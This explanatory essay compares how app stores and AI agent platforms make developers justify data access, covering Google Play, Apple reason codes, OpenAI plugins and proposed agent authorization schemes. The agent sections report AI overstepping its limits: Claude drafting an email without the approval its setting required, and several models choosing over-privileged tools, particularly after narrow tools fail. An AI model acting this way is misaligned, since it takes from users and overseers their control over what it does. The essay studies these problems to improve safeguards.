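Peddinti and colleagues take the strong response as a sign that the warnings were accurate. But developers kept 80% of the permissions they were warned about. They may have needed most of those permissions, which would mean many of the warnings were wrong, or they may not have acted on the warnings at all. The researchers did not ask developers why they kept the permissions, but recommend that later studies do so.

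A thread titled *"com.android.vending.BILLING" permission*, on the forum of Solar2D, a tool for making games and apps, describes a warning that was probably a mistake. Google had told a developer that fewer than 1% of similar apps used the in-app purchase permission. The developer's app did sell things, so it presumably needed the permission, which a payment plug-in had added automatically. Another forum member guessed that Google had grouped the app with others that had nothing to sell.

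The developer, whose app had more than 100,000 downloads, worried about losing visibility and asked how to avoid requesting the permission until a user wanted to buy something. A refusal would have been worse because it would have blocked the app from being published. But a mistaken warning can have a similar effect to a mistaken refusal if it frightens a developer into removing a useful feature. The study counts every removal as a success and does not report what the apps lost.

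Unusual apps are the most likely to receive wrong warnings. An automation app such as Tasker has few peers, so permissions it needs may look unusual compared with those of the most similar apps. Google acknowledged in 2020 that an app might have "a feature unlike all of its peers", and gave this as a reason to let the developer decide.

### When similar apps all ask for too much

Peer comparison assumes that a common permission is a necessary one. If most torch apps included the same advertising library and requested access to contacts because of it, none of their developers would receive a warning. This could easily happen, since Peddinti and colleagues cite research in which about 30 libraries were used by the vast majority of apps. They suggest that warning library developers could have a large effect.

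This blind spot extends far beyond the case the study describes, in which more than 97% of an app's peers request the same unnecessary permission. Google sends a warning only if fewer than 3% of the peers request the permission, so in a group of 200, six torch apps that ask for contacts are enough to prevent a warning to the next one. The low threshold avoids wrong warnings but misses most over-requests that more than a handful of apps share.

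A norm can also get worse over time. *Apples and Oranges* warns of a cycle in which developers benefit from requesting broad access and others copy them, until all software has full access. For example, once most translation extensions read every page, a new one that does the same looks normal.

Developers could also try to influence the comparison by publishing several similar apps that all request the permission they want. Peddinti and colleagues doubt that many would bother, because only the developer sees the warning, and the developer would not know how many apps were needed. The minimum number of installations also makes the trick harder. Determined data thieves could more simply request only the permissions that are normal for their kind of app. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* found that malicious apps increasingly request fewer permissions to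 avoid detection.

### Adding a comparison to the written reason

A written justification could deal with some of the cases that peer comparison gets wrong. The developer in the Solar2D thread could have answered the warning by explaining in one sentence that the app sells items, unlike similar apps. A reviewer could then have checked this in the app.

Comparing an app with similar ones would let reviewers ask a more precise question. Instead of asking the developer of a torch app why it needs contacts, they could use the form to point out that only 2 of 180 similar apps request them, and ask what this app does that the other 178 do not. "To improve the user experience" would not answer that. A developer who had inherited the permission from a library would also learn that it was unusual, and might remove it without writing a justification.

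Similar apps can also show that a narrower alternative works. *Apples and Oranges* describes three Chrome extensions that notified people about activity on Facebook. One could read the browsing history, another could read data on Facebook's own site, and the third could read data on every site. A reviewer could ask the third developer why the extension needs so much more access than the second. That question is fairer than asking whether a better design might exist, because the developer can look at a working example.

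A store would have to look for the apps that request the least to find such alternatives, even if those apps are a small minority. Suppose 180 of 200 translation extensions read every page and 20 work from a menu that appears when the user clicks. Google wouldn't warn the developers of the 180, even though the other 20 suggest that many of them could manage with less. Someone would still have to check that the 20 offer the same feature, since an extension that translates only highlighted text can't replace one that translates whole pages automatically. If every extension in the group requests more than it needs, the comparison won't reveal an alternative.

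Comparing an app or extension with similar ones could also help a store decide which developers' justifications to read most carefully. Hsu and colleagues found that broad access alone is a poor sign of malware in extensions, but access that is unusual for an extension's type may be more informative. In *Apples and Oranges*, Google was much more likely to have suspended extensions with many unexpected permissions. However, Google had already used this method to pick out software for attention, which may have increased the number of suspensions among these extensions.

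### The warning has probably been withdrawn

Google seems to have last publicly described the warning as in use in its February 2020 post. Google once listed privacy issues among the pre-launch report's tests, and the report had a "Security and trust" tab. That tab is gone, and the current help page, *Use a pre-launch report to identify issues*, lists only stability, compatibility, performance and accessibility. Google still advertises information about "security and privacy vulnerabilities" on a product page for the report, but that page may be out of date.

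In August 2025, Google told developers that they could still compare their apps' usage figures with those of their peers. Google may also still compare permissions internally when it reviews apps, but developers would not see those comparisons.

In *A look ahead*, Kaza (2026) announced that Google's pre-submission checks could now identify unnecessary requests for photos, but did not say whether the checks compare similar apps. Google's *Detect app issues early with pre-review checks* explains that developers can choose "Proceed anyway" for some problems and may have to select a reason, such as "This issue is incorrect". Google uses these answers to improve the checks and says the answers do not directly affect the review.

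## Apple's written purposes and coded reasons

Apple's App Store uses two kinds of justification. For contacts, location and other protected data, the developer writes a short explanation called a purpose string, which the user reads in the permission prompt. For certain technical details that could help identify a phone, such as how much storage is free, the developer chooses a reason from Apple's list and puts the code for that reason in a file inside the app. Users see no prompt for these details.

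### A sentence inside the prompt

An iPhone app must explain why it wants a permission, and the explanation, called a purpose string, appears in the system's prompt. On Android, the explanation is optional and appears on a screen the developer provides. According to Apple's *Resolving the Privacy-Sensitive Data App Rejection* (2016), an app without a purpose string shuts down when it tries to access protected data. App Review, the team that checks submissions, also rejects such apps.

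App Review then judges whether the sentence is informative. In the video *Write clear purpose strings*, a team member explains that reviewers try an app as a new user would and read each prompt when it appears. They look for a specific explanation of how the app will use the data, with an example. A navigation app fails if its prompt gives only "To use location" as the reason. It would pass if the prompt explained that the app uses the location to recommend a route and give turn-by-turn directions.

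Another example in the video shows the limits of this test. A social network requests permission to track its users because "your data will be used to provide a better experience", which is too vague. The corrected version gives personalised advertising as the purpose. This helps users make a better decision, but the app still requests the same tracking.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also tell developers to request only data relevant to the app's core functionality and, where possible, to use a picker instead of requesting access to all of a user's photos or contacts. Developers should also offer an alternative to users who refuse, such as typing in an address instead of sharing their location. A user who doubts the reason given in a purpose string can therefore often refuse access and keep using the app.

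Developers also have to explain access by the libraries in their apps. If a library contains code that could read the user's location, Apple tells the developer to write a purpose string or remove the code.

Apple's *App Review* page lists unclear data requests among the most common problems with submissions. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives 2.1 million rejections out of 9.1 million submissions, or 23%. That total covers rejections for any reason, such as crashes or broken links, so it doesn't show how often a purpose string was the cause.

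### Reason codes for free disk space

An app can sometimes recognise a phone without reading any personal data. It can combine details such as the phone's model, screen resolution and operating system into a "fingerprint" that identifies the user across apps and websites, as MacRumors' *Apple Developers Required to Justify Use of Some APIs in Latest Move* (2023) explains. The exact amount of free storage could also help identify a phone, because two apps that read the same number of free bytes at the same moment are probably on the same device.

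At its developer conference in June 2023, Apple announced that developers would have to give an approved reason for using functions that reveal details used for fingerprinting. Apple chose this rule because ordinary apps need these functions, so a ban would not work. Asking the user for permission would not work either, because Apple forbids fingerprinting even when a user has agreed to tracking. Apple published the list of functions and reasons in July. The rule covers five groups of functions: file timestamps, the time since the phone started, free disk space, active keyboards, and user defaults, where apps store their settings.

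The developer declares the reason in a privacy manifest. According to Apple's *Privacy manifest files*, this file records which data an app or library collects, whether the app or library tracks users, and why it uses any of the restricted functions. Unlike an Android manifest, the file does not request permissions.

The table shows three of the codes for free disk space and how a podcast app might use each one. A fourth code, B728.1, is for health-research apps.

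| Code | Permitted use | May the information leave the phone? | Use in a podcast app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85F4.1 | Show the user how much space is free | Only to the same person's other device over a local network, for display there and with explicit permission | A storage page in the settings |
| E174.1 | Check whether files will fit, or delete files when space is low, in a way users can notice | No, though the app may avoid downloading files that won't fit | Cancelling a download that is too large |
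| 7D9E.1 | Include the figure in an optional bug report and show it prominently | Only after the user chooses to send that report | A report about failed downloads |

Each code states both a purpose and what the developer may do with the information. A purpose string such as "Checks that episodes will fit" could be true even if the podcast app also sent the amount of free space to an advertising company. A developer who declares E174.1 agrees not to send it to one. Apple's *Describing use of required reason API* also forbids developers to use the information for tracking or for any reason they have not declared.

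### When no code fits

Apple phased the rule in. In *List of APIs that require declared reasons now available*, it said that developers who uploaded apps without the necessary reasons would be notified from autumn 2023. In *Privacy updates for App Store submissions* (2024), it added email warnings from 13 March 2024 and made the reasons compulsory for uploads from 1 May. If the podcast app's developer declares no reason, Apple's upload system should now refuse the app.

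A developer whose use fits none of the codes has to find another way to build the feature or ask Apple to approve a new reason. Apple accepts requests only for uses that benefit the app's users.

Developers found a gap in the list before the deadline. The original code for user defaults, CA92.1, covered only settings that a single app could access. Many apps share settings with an extension, such as a keyboard by the same developer. In the forum thread *Will UserDefaults via App Group be disallowed?*, a developer warned that the gap was a serious problem and urged others to request a new reason. Apple then added 1C8F.1, which permits sharing between an app and its extensions.

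Google also expanded its SMS exceptions after complaints, but each developer still had to persuade a reviewer that their app qualified. Once Apple added the reason code 1C8F.1, any developer with the same need could select it. However, a developer with an unusual but legitimate feature may have to wait for Apple to add a suitable code.

Developers sometimes discover a questionable use of data when they can't find a code that fits it. In *Clarification on Disk Space APIs*, a developer described an app that warned users when space was low, which fits E174.1. The app also recorded the available space and uploaded the records under certain conditions. E174.1 doesn't allow that, and 7D9E.1 allows it only in a bug report that the user chooses to send. The developer, who noticed the conflict while trying to choose a code, could improve privacy by stopping the uploads or letting users decide whether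 to send a report.

A use is harder to fix when it comes from someone else's code. A developer in the thread *Complience with Apples Required Reason API* traced a warning about disk space to a plug-in that provided information about the device. The app did not use the disk-space figure, so the developer could not honestly declare any of the reasons. Removing the function was the obvious solution, but it was part of the plug-in.

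Apple tries to get the reason from whoever wrote the code. A library that uses a restricted function must have its own privacy manifest rather than rely on the app's. This avoids the problem faced by Kajabi's customers, who had to explain a permission that somebody else had put in their apps. But a library's author may not know what each app will do with the information. For file timestamps and user defaults, Apple has a special code for libraries that only pass the information to the app. None of the four disk-space codes covers this case.

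### What the upload check can catch

The Kotlin programming language's guide *Privacy manifest for iOS apps* describes Apple's check as automatic code analysis. The software can detect that an app calls a disk-space function and look for a matching reason code in the privacy manifest.

Apple's check can also detect a reason code from the wrong group. Broadcom's *Resolving ITMS-91055* reproduces an error message about a library whose manifest listed C617.1, a code for reading file timestamps, as the reason for using user defaults. The app's developer received the message, although the mistake was in the library's manifest.

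The check may not catch every missing reason. In the thread *Describing use of required reason API - current status*, a developer reported that Apple accepted a build uploaded after 1 May 2024 without a privacy manifest and approved it for outside testers. Another developer suggested that Apple might have exempted the build because an earlier version used the same libraries. This is one person's experience with a test build, so it does not show that Apple failed to enforce the rule for published apps.

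A false reason is much harder to catch than a missing one. If the podcast app declares E174.1, the check can confirm that this is a disk-space code, but not that the app keeps the figure on the phone. To measure how often developers break such promises, researchers could run apps on phones with known amounts of free space and look for those figures in the data the apps send. Encryption would make this difficult, and an app could send a rounded or disguised figure. The test would also cover only the features the researchers tried.

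Apple enforces one part of the privacy manifest while the app is running. Developers must list the internet domains their app uses for tracking, and the phone blocks connections to those domains if the user has not allowed tracking. This protects users from careless tracking, but it also gives dishonest developers a reason to leave domains off the list.

### Do reasons inform people or persuade them?

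*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested how giving a reason and changing the timing of a permission request affect users' decisions. In the study, 473 people in the US each tried interactive copies of four Android apps, from a set of 30, with a goal in each app, such as holding a conference call. The app requested a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without a reason. Participants then said whether they would grant it.

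The researchers estimated that people would grant 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and 92% of those made at the relevant moment with one. The paper's odds ratios imply about 81% for better timing alone and 89% for a reason alone, so the reason made more difference than the timing. Giving a reason raised the odds of success by 173%, though the paper describes such requests as 173% more likely to succeed. For requests at launch, a reason raised the chance of success by about a fifth, from 74% to about 89%.

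Participants also felt better informed when they saw a reason. The improvement was about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale for requests at launch and 0.3 points for later requests, when the app already gave some context. Reasons had no significant effect on how much control people felt they had over the decision.

#### The content or just the presence of a reason

The experiment can't show whether people responded to the content of the reason or simply to seeing one. Every reason named a plausible purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops. No participant saw an empty reason for comparison, such as "this app needs the permission to work properly".

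Participants' memories suggest that the content of the reasons does not fully explain why they increased approvals. When asked what the reasons had said, participants answered correctly 49% of the time, and 45% of their answers were unrelated. Some may have read a reason and then forgotten it, or misunderstood the question. Elbitar and colleagues repeated the analysis using only participants who recalled at least one reason, and reasons increased approvals about as much as before. But a fairer test would have compared these participants with those who recalled nothing.

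Elbitar and colleagues found that reasons increased approvals and made people feel better informed. Their study doesn't show that reasons helped anyone tell necessary access from unnecessary access. The researchers had checked the apps and chosen suitable purposes themselves, so participants never saw a false reason. Their conclusion that "just the presence of rationales is beneficial" therefore goes too far if "beneficial" means that people made better decisions.

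Although 57% of participants correctly said that the app's developer had written the reasons, 37% thought the text came from the operating system. This mistake could be especially harmful on an iPhone, where the developer's words appear in Apple's prompt. Elbitar and colleagues suggest introducing the reason with the app's name and "says", so users know whose claim they are reading.

#### From users to reviewers

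Reviewers are in a better position than the participants in this study. They can test the app, compare it with the rules and ask the developer for more information. They also don't need to use the app for a conference call, so they have less reason to approve a request just to get on with a task.

A well-written reason might persuade Apple's reviewers to approve a request they should reject. They handled about 25,000 submissions a day in 2025, and Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours. Under that pressure, a clear explanation could make a request seem more reasonable than it is. Consistent with this concern, Apple approved KDE Connect after its developers submitted a better explanation, though in that case the access was probably justified.

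The study of users can't show whether this happens. A direct test would give trained reviewers the same apps with a true reason, a false one, an empty one or none. If false reasons led to nearly as many approvals as true ones, the requirement would be making requests more persuasive without making the review more accurate. Researchers would also need to count wrong rejections, since reviewers could avoid every wrong approval by rejecting everything.

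### A fixed list or the developer's own words

Codes are easier to check in bulk than purpose strings. Apple could find every podcast app that declares E174.1 and look more closely at those that send unusual amounts of data. To do the same with purpose strings, it would have to decide whether thousands of differently worded sentences meant the same thing. Codes also leave less room for vagueness, because every developer who selects E174.1 accepts the same limits.

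A fixed list works best when the legitimate uses are few and easy to predict. Apps have few reasons to check free disk space, but they use contacts for purposes as different as blocking spam and planning a wedding. Free text lets a developer explain a use that the store did not expect. It also gives a reviewer more to question. If a developer claims to need the whole address book to plan a wedding, the reviewer can ask why a contact picker would not work. A code doesn't include the developer's reason for rejecting a narrower alternative.

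A list can also make lying easier by showing dishonest developers which answers are acceptable. But a precise false answer may be easier to disprove than a vague one. If a developer declares E174.1 and the app uploads the amount of free space to an advertiser, the developer has clearly broken their promise. If they had written only that the app used the information "to improve downloads", they could argue that the advertiser was helping with that.

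A store could combine coded and written reasons by using codes for common cases and free text for anything else, as Google's contacts form does with its list of uses and "Other" box. A reviewer would know from the code which limits apply, and the developer could explain in a sentence why this particular app needs the access. Someone would still have to compare both with what the app does.

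## What AI agents and their tools must justify today

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as an email account or a bank's website. An app has a fairly settled purpose, but an agent gets a new one with every instruction, which complicates the idea of justifying its access. OpenAI and Google now have rules for the software that agents use, but these mostly require developers to describe the software accurately and rarely require them to explain why an agent needs the access.

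### How an agent gets access

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents work with the example of a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent's software sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools, which are programs that each do one kind of job, such as fetching a forecast or writing a file. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes the task.

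An agent may also have skills, which are written instructions for using tools to do a task. Online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. Pirch and colleagues point out that the tools a model calls depend on the model, the task and the other text in its context, as well as on the skill.

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to the servers that run the tools. A connector links an agent to an online account, such as a Gmail account. The user usually approves the link through OAuth, which lets a program use an account on another service without being given the password. The developer decides which scopes (permissions over the account, such as reading files) to request, and the user approves them, but the model determines how the agent uses them.

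### A new purpose with every task

A backup app needs a person's files for the same reason every day. An agent with the same access might summarise a contract on Monday and look for a holiday photo on Tuesday. It needs one document for the first task and a folder of pictures for the second, so the reason for Monday's access does not justify Tuesday's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task, the relevant documents or who may receive them. The scope also does not expire when the agent finishes.

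*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. It could offer a narrower scope for transfers of up to $500, but that would still let the agent send $499 to a stranger. No scope written in advance can express "a quarter of my balance". A proposed OAuth extension lets a request include the exact amount and recipient, but the user would then have to approve every step.

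*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates limits on the resources an agent may use from limits on the actions it may take for the user. It proposes turning plain-language instructions into structured rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. App stores have mostly dealt with limits on resources. They can do this because an app's code largely determines its actions, while an agent with access to a mailbox could do almost anything with it.

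### OpenAI stopped asking for written reasons

The closest thing agents have to an app store is OpenAI's plugin directory, which serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. Its developer gives each MCP tool three true-or-false labels:

- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.
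- `openWorldHint` is true if the tool deals with the public internet or other open-ended destinations.

These labels can determine whether the user sees a prompt. According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, but may run one labelled read-only without asking if the user has chosen permissive settings. These rules depend on labels and settings, not on whether the agent has a good reason for the call. If a developer wrongly labels a deletion tool as read-only and harmless, users could therefore get no warning.

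OpenAI used to require a written justification for every label. Its *ChatGPT App Submission Import*, a template for the submission form, has three required text fields per tool, so a plugin with ten tools needed thirty explanations. The template accepts any text that isn't blank. It also describes the completed file as "Codex-generated", so an AI system could write the reasons without the developer giving them much thought.

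An earlier version of the rules, in OpenAI's *Plugins*, asked for "a detailed justification for each" label. The current version, *Plugin guidelines*, says justifications are "no longer required". If an automated check flags a label, the developer can appeal and explain the label. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still refers to justifications, presumably because OpenAI has not finished updating its documentation. It warns that a justification cannot override a label. If a tool is labeled as making changes, calling it "functionally read-only" in the justification has no effect.

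The old requirement checked whether developers had labeled a tool accurately, not whether the tool was necessary. The developer of an email plugin had to explain why deleting a message counted as destructive, but not why the plugin needed to delete messages when it could archive them. Dropping the justifications therefore removed a check on accuracy, which automated scans may perform as well or better.

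Writing the explanations could still help honest developers find mistakes. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim described being asked in a rejection notice for "a clear justification" of each label. While working out how to respond, the developer found a tool labeled read-only that created a session on the company's server, and planned to correct the mistake. The labels were also unclear, and a reply in the same thread, apparently from OpenAI, admitted that `openWorldHint` "isn't super well-defined". The current guidelines define all three labels in more detail.

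#### What reviewers see instead

Developers who embed web pages in a plugin must still explain what each page does, why the plugin embeds it and who controls its domain. For account access, OpenAI requires developers to request only the permissions the plugin needs and to tell users about each one. But OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* only requires developers to list these permissions, called scopes, in a configuration file, without giving a reason for each one.

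Reviewers rely more on demonstrations. The developer of a plugin with an MCP server supplies a video, five requests the plugin should handle, three it should not, and a test account if users must sign in. In OpenAI's example, a plugin that searches notes should not carry out a request to delete them all. These negative tests usefully supplement the kind of video Google Play requires, which shows a feature working but not its limits. However, the developer chooses all eight tests and is unlikely to pick one that the plugin fails.

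Reviewers also have less to inspect than they do with an ordinary app. A plugin's tools run on the developer's server, and OpenAI keeps a copy of their definitions but not of the server's code. Chrome bans remote code in extensions, but these plugins depend on it. OpenAI scans the definitions daily and runs automated checks on any changes, but the developer can change the code behind an unchanged definition without another review. For example, a tool for searching notes could start copying them to an advertiser while its name, description and labels stayed the same.

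### Google Play's rule for functions offered to agents

Android apps can also offer their features directly to agents. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Android expands agentic AI tools with AppFunctions and On-Device Automation Framework* describes AppFunctions, which lets assistants such as Google's Gemini find and run functions in other developers' apps. For example, a notes app could offer a function that creates a note, so the user would not have to open the app.

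From 14 April 2027, Google will require developers who build AppFunctions to comply with all existing Google Play policies. It will also prohibit AppFunctions from deceiving or manipulating AI agents, bypassing security controls or interfering with other apps. Google's notice of these rules does not require a declaration, although the notices for local-network access and contact management on the same page do. Developers therefore apparently won't have to explain why an agent should be able to use a particular function.

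The ban on manipulating agents deals with a problem that ordinary app listings rarely cause. People read an app's description before installing it, but a model may act on a function's description as soon as it reads it. OpenAI similarly bans descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over others. Both rules help an agent choose fairly between tools, but neither limits what the agent does with the tool it chooses.

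### When the setting and the behaviour differ

If nobody reviews an agent's reasons in advance, users depend on the agent's own permission settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested these settings in five commercial products in late May and early June 2026. They set up each product in a clean environment and, where they could, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They asked it to do the same tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

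| Product | Control offered to users | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking |
| Claude Cowork, which works on local files | Approval for access such as reading or deleting files in a folder | Old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
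| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Approval for every action covered by a permission | Users could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser | None | It used Gmail freely, although ordinary chat needed permission |
| Codex | Approval by the user, or optional review by a language model | The choice applied to every tool in the session |

The clearest mismatch was in Claude, which created an email draft without asking even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer, on 2 July.

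Claude's inference was reasonable in one sense, because the researchers had asked for a draft, and a draft does little harm until someone sends it. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" expects to decide whether the tool runs, and the only way to stop Claude from deciding was to block the tool altogether. Claude also gave its explanation after the action, and a model's account of its own decision may not reflect how the software made it.

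Claude Cowork's settings were misleading about how long access lasted. A warning implied that starting a new task would end a permission to delete files, but the permission remained in the old session and worked again when the researchers reopened that session. The app store equivalent would be an app that could still read a person's contacts after they switched the permission off.

These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could not see their internal workings, so the results describe only how the products behaved over a few weeks in 2026. The broader pattern may last longer. The products tended either to interrupt users with frequent prompts, which people often approve without much thought, or to let a language model decide with little explanation.

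Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research designs for letting users control agents' permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The researchers classified the designs by how users set rules and how the software interprets and enforces them, but none of their categories covers why an agent needs access. Some designs don't need a separate reason because they use the task itself to decide what the agent may do.

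### Matching scopes to the task

A second model can check whether each scope an agent requests fits the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025), a paper from the networking company Cisco, describes such a system. A trusted intermediary records the user's original request before the agent sees it. When the agent requests scopes, the server that grants them compares them with this record and approves only the ones that fit. The access ends with the task. If a user asks for a list of search services and the agent also requests permission to list subscriptions, the server should refuse that permission.

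The study tested two ways of making this comparison. The first asks a model to describe an ideal tool for the task, then checks whether the requested tool is the closest match among those available. It wrongly refused 45% of the suitable tools in the main test, even though each task needed only one. The second asks a model directly whether the tool suits the task, and it did much better.

To test the methods, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 real MCP servers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools, and the researchers added requests for unsuitable tools. They also used Toucan, an existing dataset whose tasks tend to spell out each step. The table shows the results for the second method. Its figures for wrong approvals are calculated from the paper's precision and recall scores, which imply roughly equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable requests.

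| Tools the task needs | Wrong refusals, ASTRA | Wrong approvals, ASTRA | Wrong refusals, Toucan | Wrong approvals, Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | About 7% | 0% | About 19% |
| Two | 18% | About 10% | 12% | About 23% |
| Three | 43% | About 13% | 14% | About 21% |

The rates in the table are for individual tools, but a task can fail if the agent lacks one tool it needs. If the server refuses each of three necessary tools 43% of the time, and the errors are independent, the agent gets all three about 19% of the time (0.57³). The task would then fail about 81% of the time, close to the 78% that El Helou and colleagues report for whole tasks.

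Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4o, but small errors would still add up over long tasks. A check that wrongly refuses 1% of necessary tools would interfere with nearly 10% of tasks that need ten tools. The easier wording in Toucan reduced wrong refusals for three-tool tasks, so asking users to be more explicit might help. The test does not show how well the method resists attackers, because the researchers picked the unsuitable tools at random, while a malicious agent would request something that sounded relevant.

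Even a perfect match between tool and task would not solve the problem in the bank example. The server would approve the transfer tool because it suits the task of sending Bob $100. Unless something else limited the amount, the agent could then send him $1,000.

### Deriving permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues address this with PAuth, which checks the details of each action as well as the choice of tool. They illustrate it with a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request in these steps:

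1. **Register the task.** The user signs the text of the request so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent passes it to Citi and Chase.
2. **Work out the expected action.** A language model at Chase translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts a rule for the payment: if *b* is the Citi balance, Chase should pay Citi exactly *b*/4, provided that *b* > 1,000.
3. **Get the balance.** Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200 and attaches a digital signature, so Chase can detect a false figure.
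4. **Check the payment.** The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200/4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first. The user approves the task once instead of every step, and the agent keeps no permission after it finishes.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They then tried 634 actions that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a budget check. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked for the user's approval. It let 71 of the tasks run without interruption as originally worded, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones.

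The 71% figure is a better guide to how often PAuth would interrupt people. One original task was to "check and update my rent payment", and the rewritten version gave the new amount, $1,200. People often give such tasks to an agent because they have not looked up the details. The agent can look them up and propose a more specific request, but the user then has to confirm it in another prompt and notice if the agent has inserted the wrong amount.

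PAuth's perfect score against departures from the task is impressive but less surprising than it looks, because the researchers created those departures by changing details that PAuth compares exactly. It should catch them whenever its model has translated the task correctly. Two of the researchers checked the resulting rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors. They argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate action rather than permit a harmful one, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. But if the agent and the bank's model misread an ambiguous request in the same way, the bank would approve the mistake.

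PAuth shows every service involved the full text of the task, so a request that combines a payment with a message to a doctor would reveal the message to the bank. Each service must also install PAuth or use a trusted intermediary. The model's work is cheap, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests.

Neither design checks whether the user's request was wise or whether a more private approach would have worked. If someone tells an agent to send their whole address book to a wedding planner, sending it is consistent with the task. Google's contacts form would require the developer to explain why a picker is not enough, but PAuth would carry out the instruction.

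### How often do agents ask for too much?

Nobody seems to have counted how many agent tools and skills request more permissions than they need, the way researchers have for Android apps and Chrome extensions. Those studies compared declared permissions with code. That could work for an MCP tool if researchers had its server's code, but it would not work for most skills, because the model decides which tools to call each time a skill runs.

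The closest evidence concerns agents that give permissions to other agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to decide whether satellite images justified a reported change to a boundary. The agent assigned the images, the survey data and the legal definition to three assistants. When the main agent was a model trained to grant precise permissions, it gave each assistant fewer tools and access to less of the workspace than the untrained version did, and still completed the task. The untrained model had therefore granted more than the work required, but this one illustrative case doesn't show how common the problem is.

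An agent's needs can also change while it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of proposed controls, concludes that delegating access requires both a way to verify its limits and rules for updating them. One system in the survey keeps a history of each session so that it can reject forbidden combinations of actions, even if each action would be acceptable alone.

Researchers could measure how much unnecessary access agents request by giving them the same set of tasks and recording which scopes, files and tools each agent had access to and which it used. This would find unused access, but an agent that read an entire mailbox to find one receipt would appear to have needed all of it. To detect that, researchers would have to repeat the task with less access and see whether the agent could still finish.

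## A justification form for an AI plan, worked through

An AI system that writes out its plan before acting gives a reviewer something to check. In one such design, which Eric Drexler calls an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others compare and criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget. For a trip, one system might suggest several itineraries and another might make the reservations once the traveller has chosen. A single powerful model could fill any or all of these roles.

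Drexler says that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection" but doesn't specify what an explanation should contain. An explanation modeled on the app stores' forms could list what access each step of the plan needs and why less would not be enough.

### Two plans, different access

Planning should account for access because two plans for the same task can need very different permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant writing a report, which could either process approved records locally or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. A reviewer who sees only the second plan may think all its permissions are necessary, although the task doesn't require them. The survey therefore recommends looking first for a good enough plan π whose required permissions, A(π), are all within the set already granted, G (A(π)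 ⊆ G). The system should request more access only if it finds no such plan.

Many models don't choose the narrower route by themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the narrow ones failed temporarily the first time. Six models used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of the tasks. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 35 after two narrow tools had failed.

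Showing the model how much access each tool has helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In the model that improved most, the labels reduced premature use of powerful tools from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels about response time, added as a control, did not reduce it in any model. However, the access labels often only delayed the problem, because models tried each narrow tool once and then switched to a powerful one. When the researchers also told the most improved model to use the least access necessary, it completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

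A form that makes a model state its access might have a similar effect, although this experiment did not require reasons. Newer models may also choose better without such a form.

### Moving one meeting

Suppose that on Monday morning Dana tells an assistant, "Move Tuesday's meeting with Priya to later this week." Priya is a client, and Dana's colleague Tom will also attend. Both have emailed Dana about when they are free. The assistant requests permission to read and send any mail and to read and edit the whole calendar, with no end date. Its stated reason is "to manage your meetings efficiently".

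A reviewer could test this request against the five criteria that Bankhead listed for Google Play's SMS and call-log rule.

| Criterion | Whole mailbox and calendar | Reduced request |
|---|---|---|
| Would an average user understand the need? | No: moving a meeting does not explain access to bank statements | Yes: the guests' available times are in the two threads |
| Benefit to the user | The meeting moves | The same |
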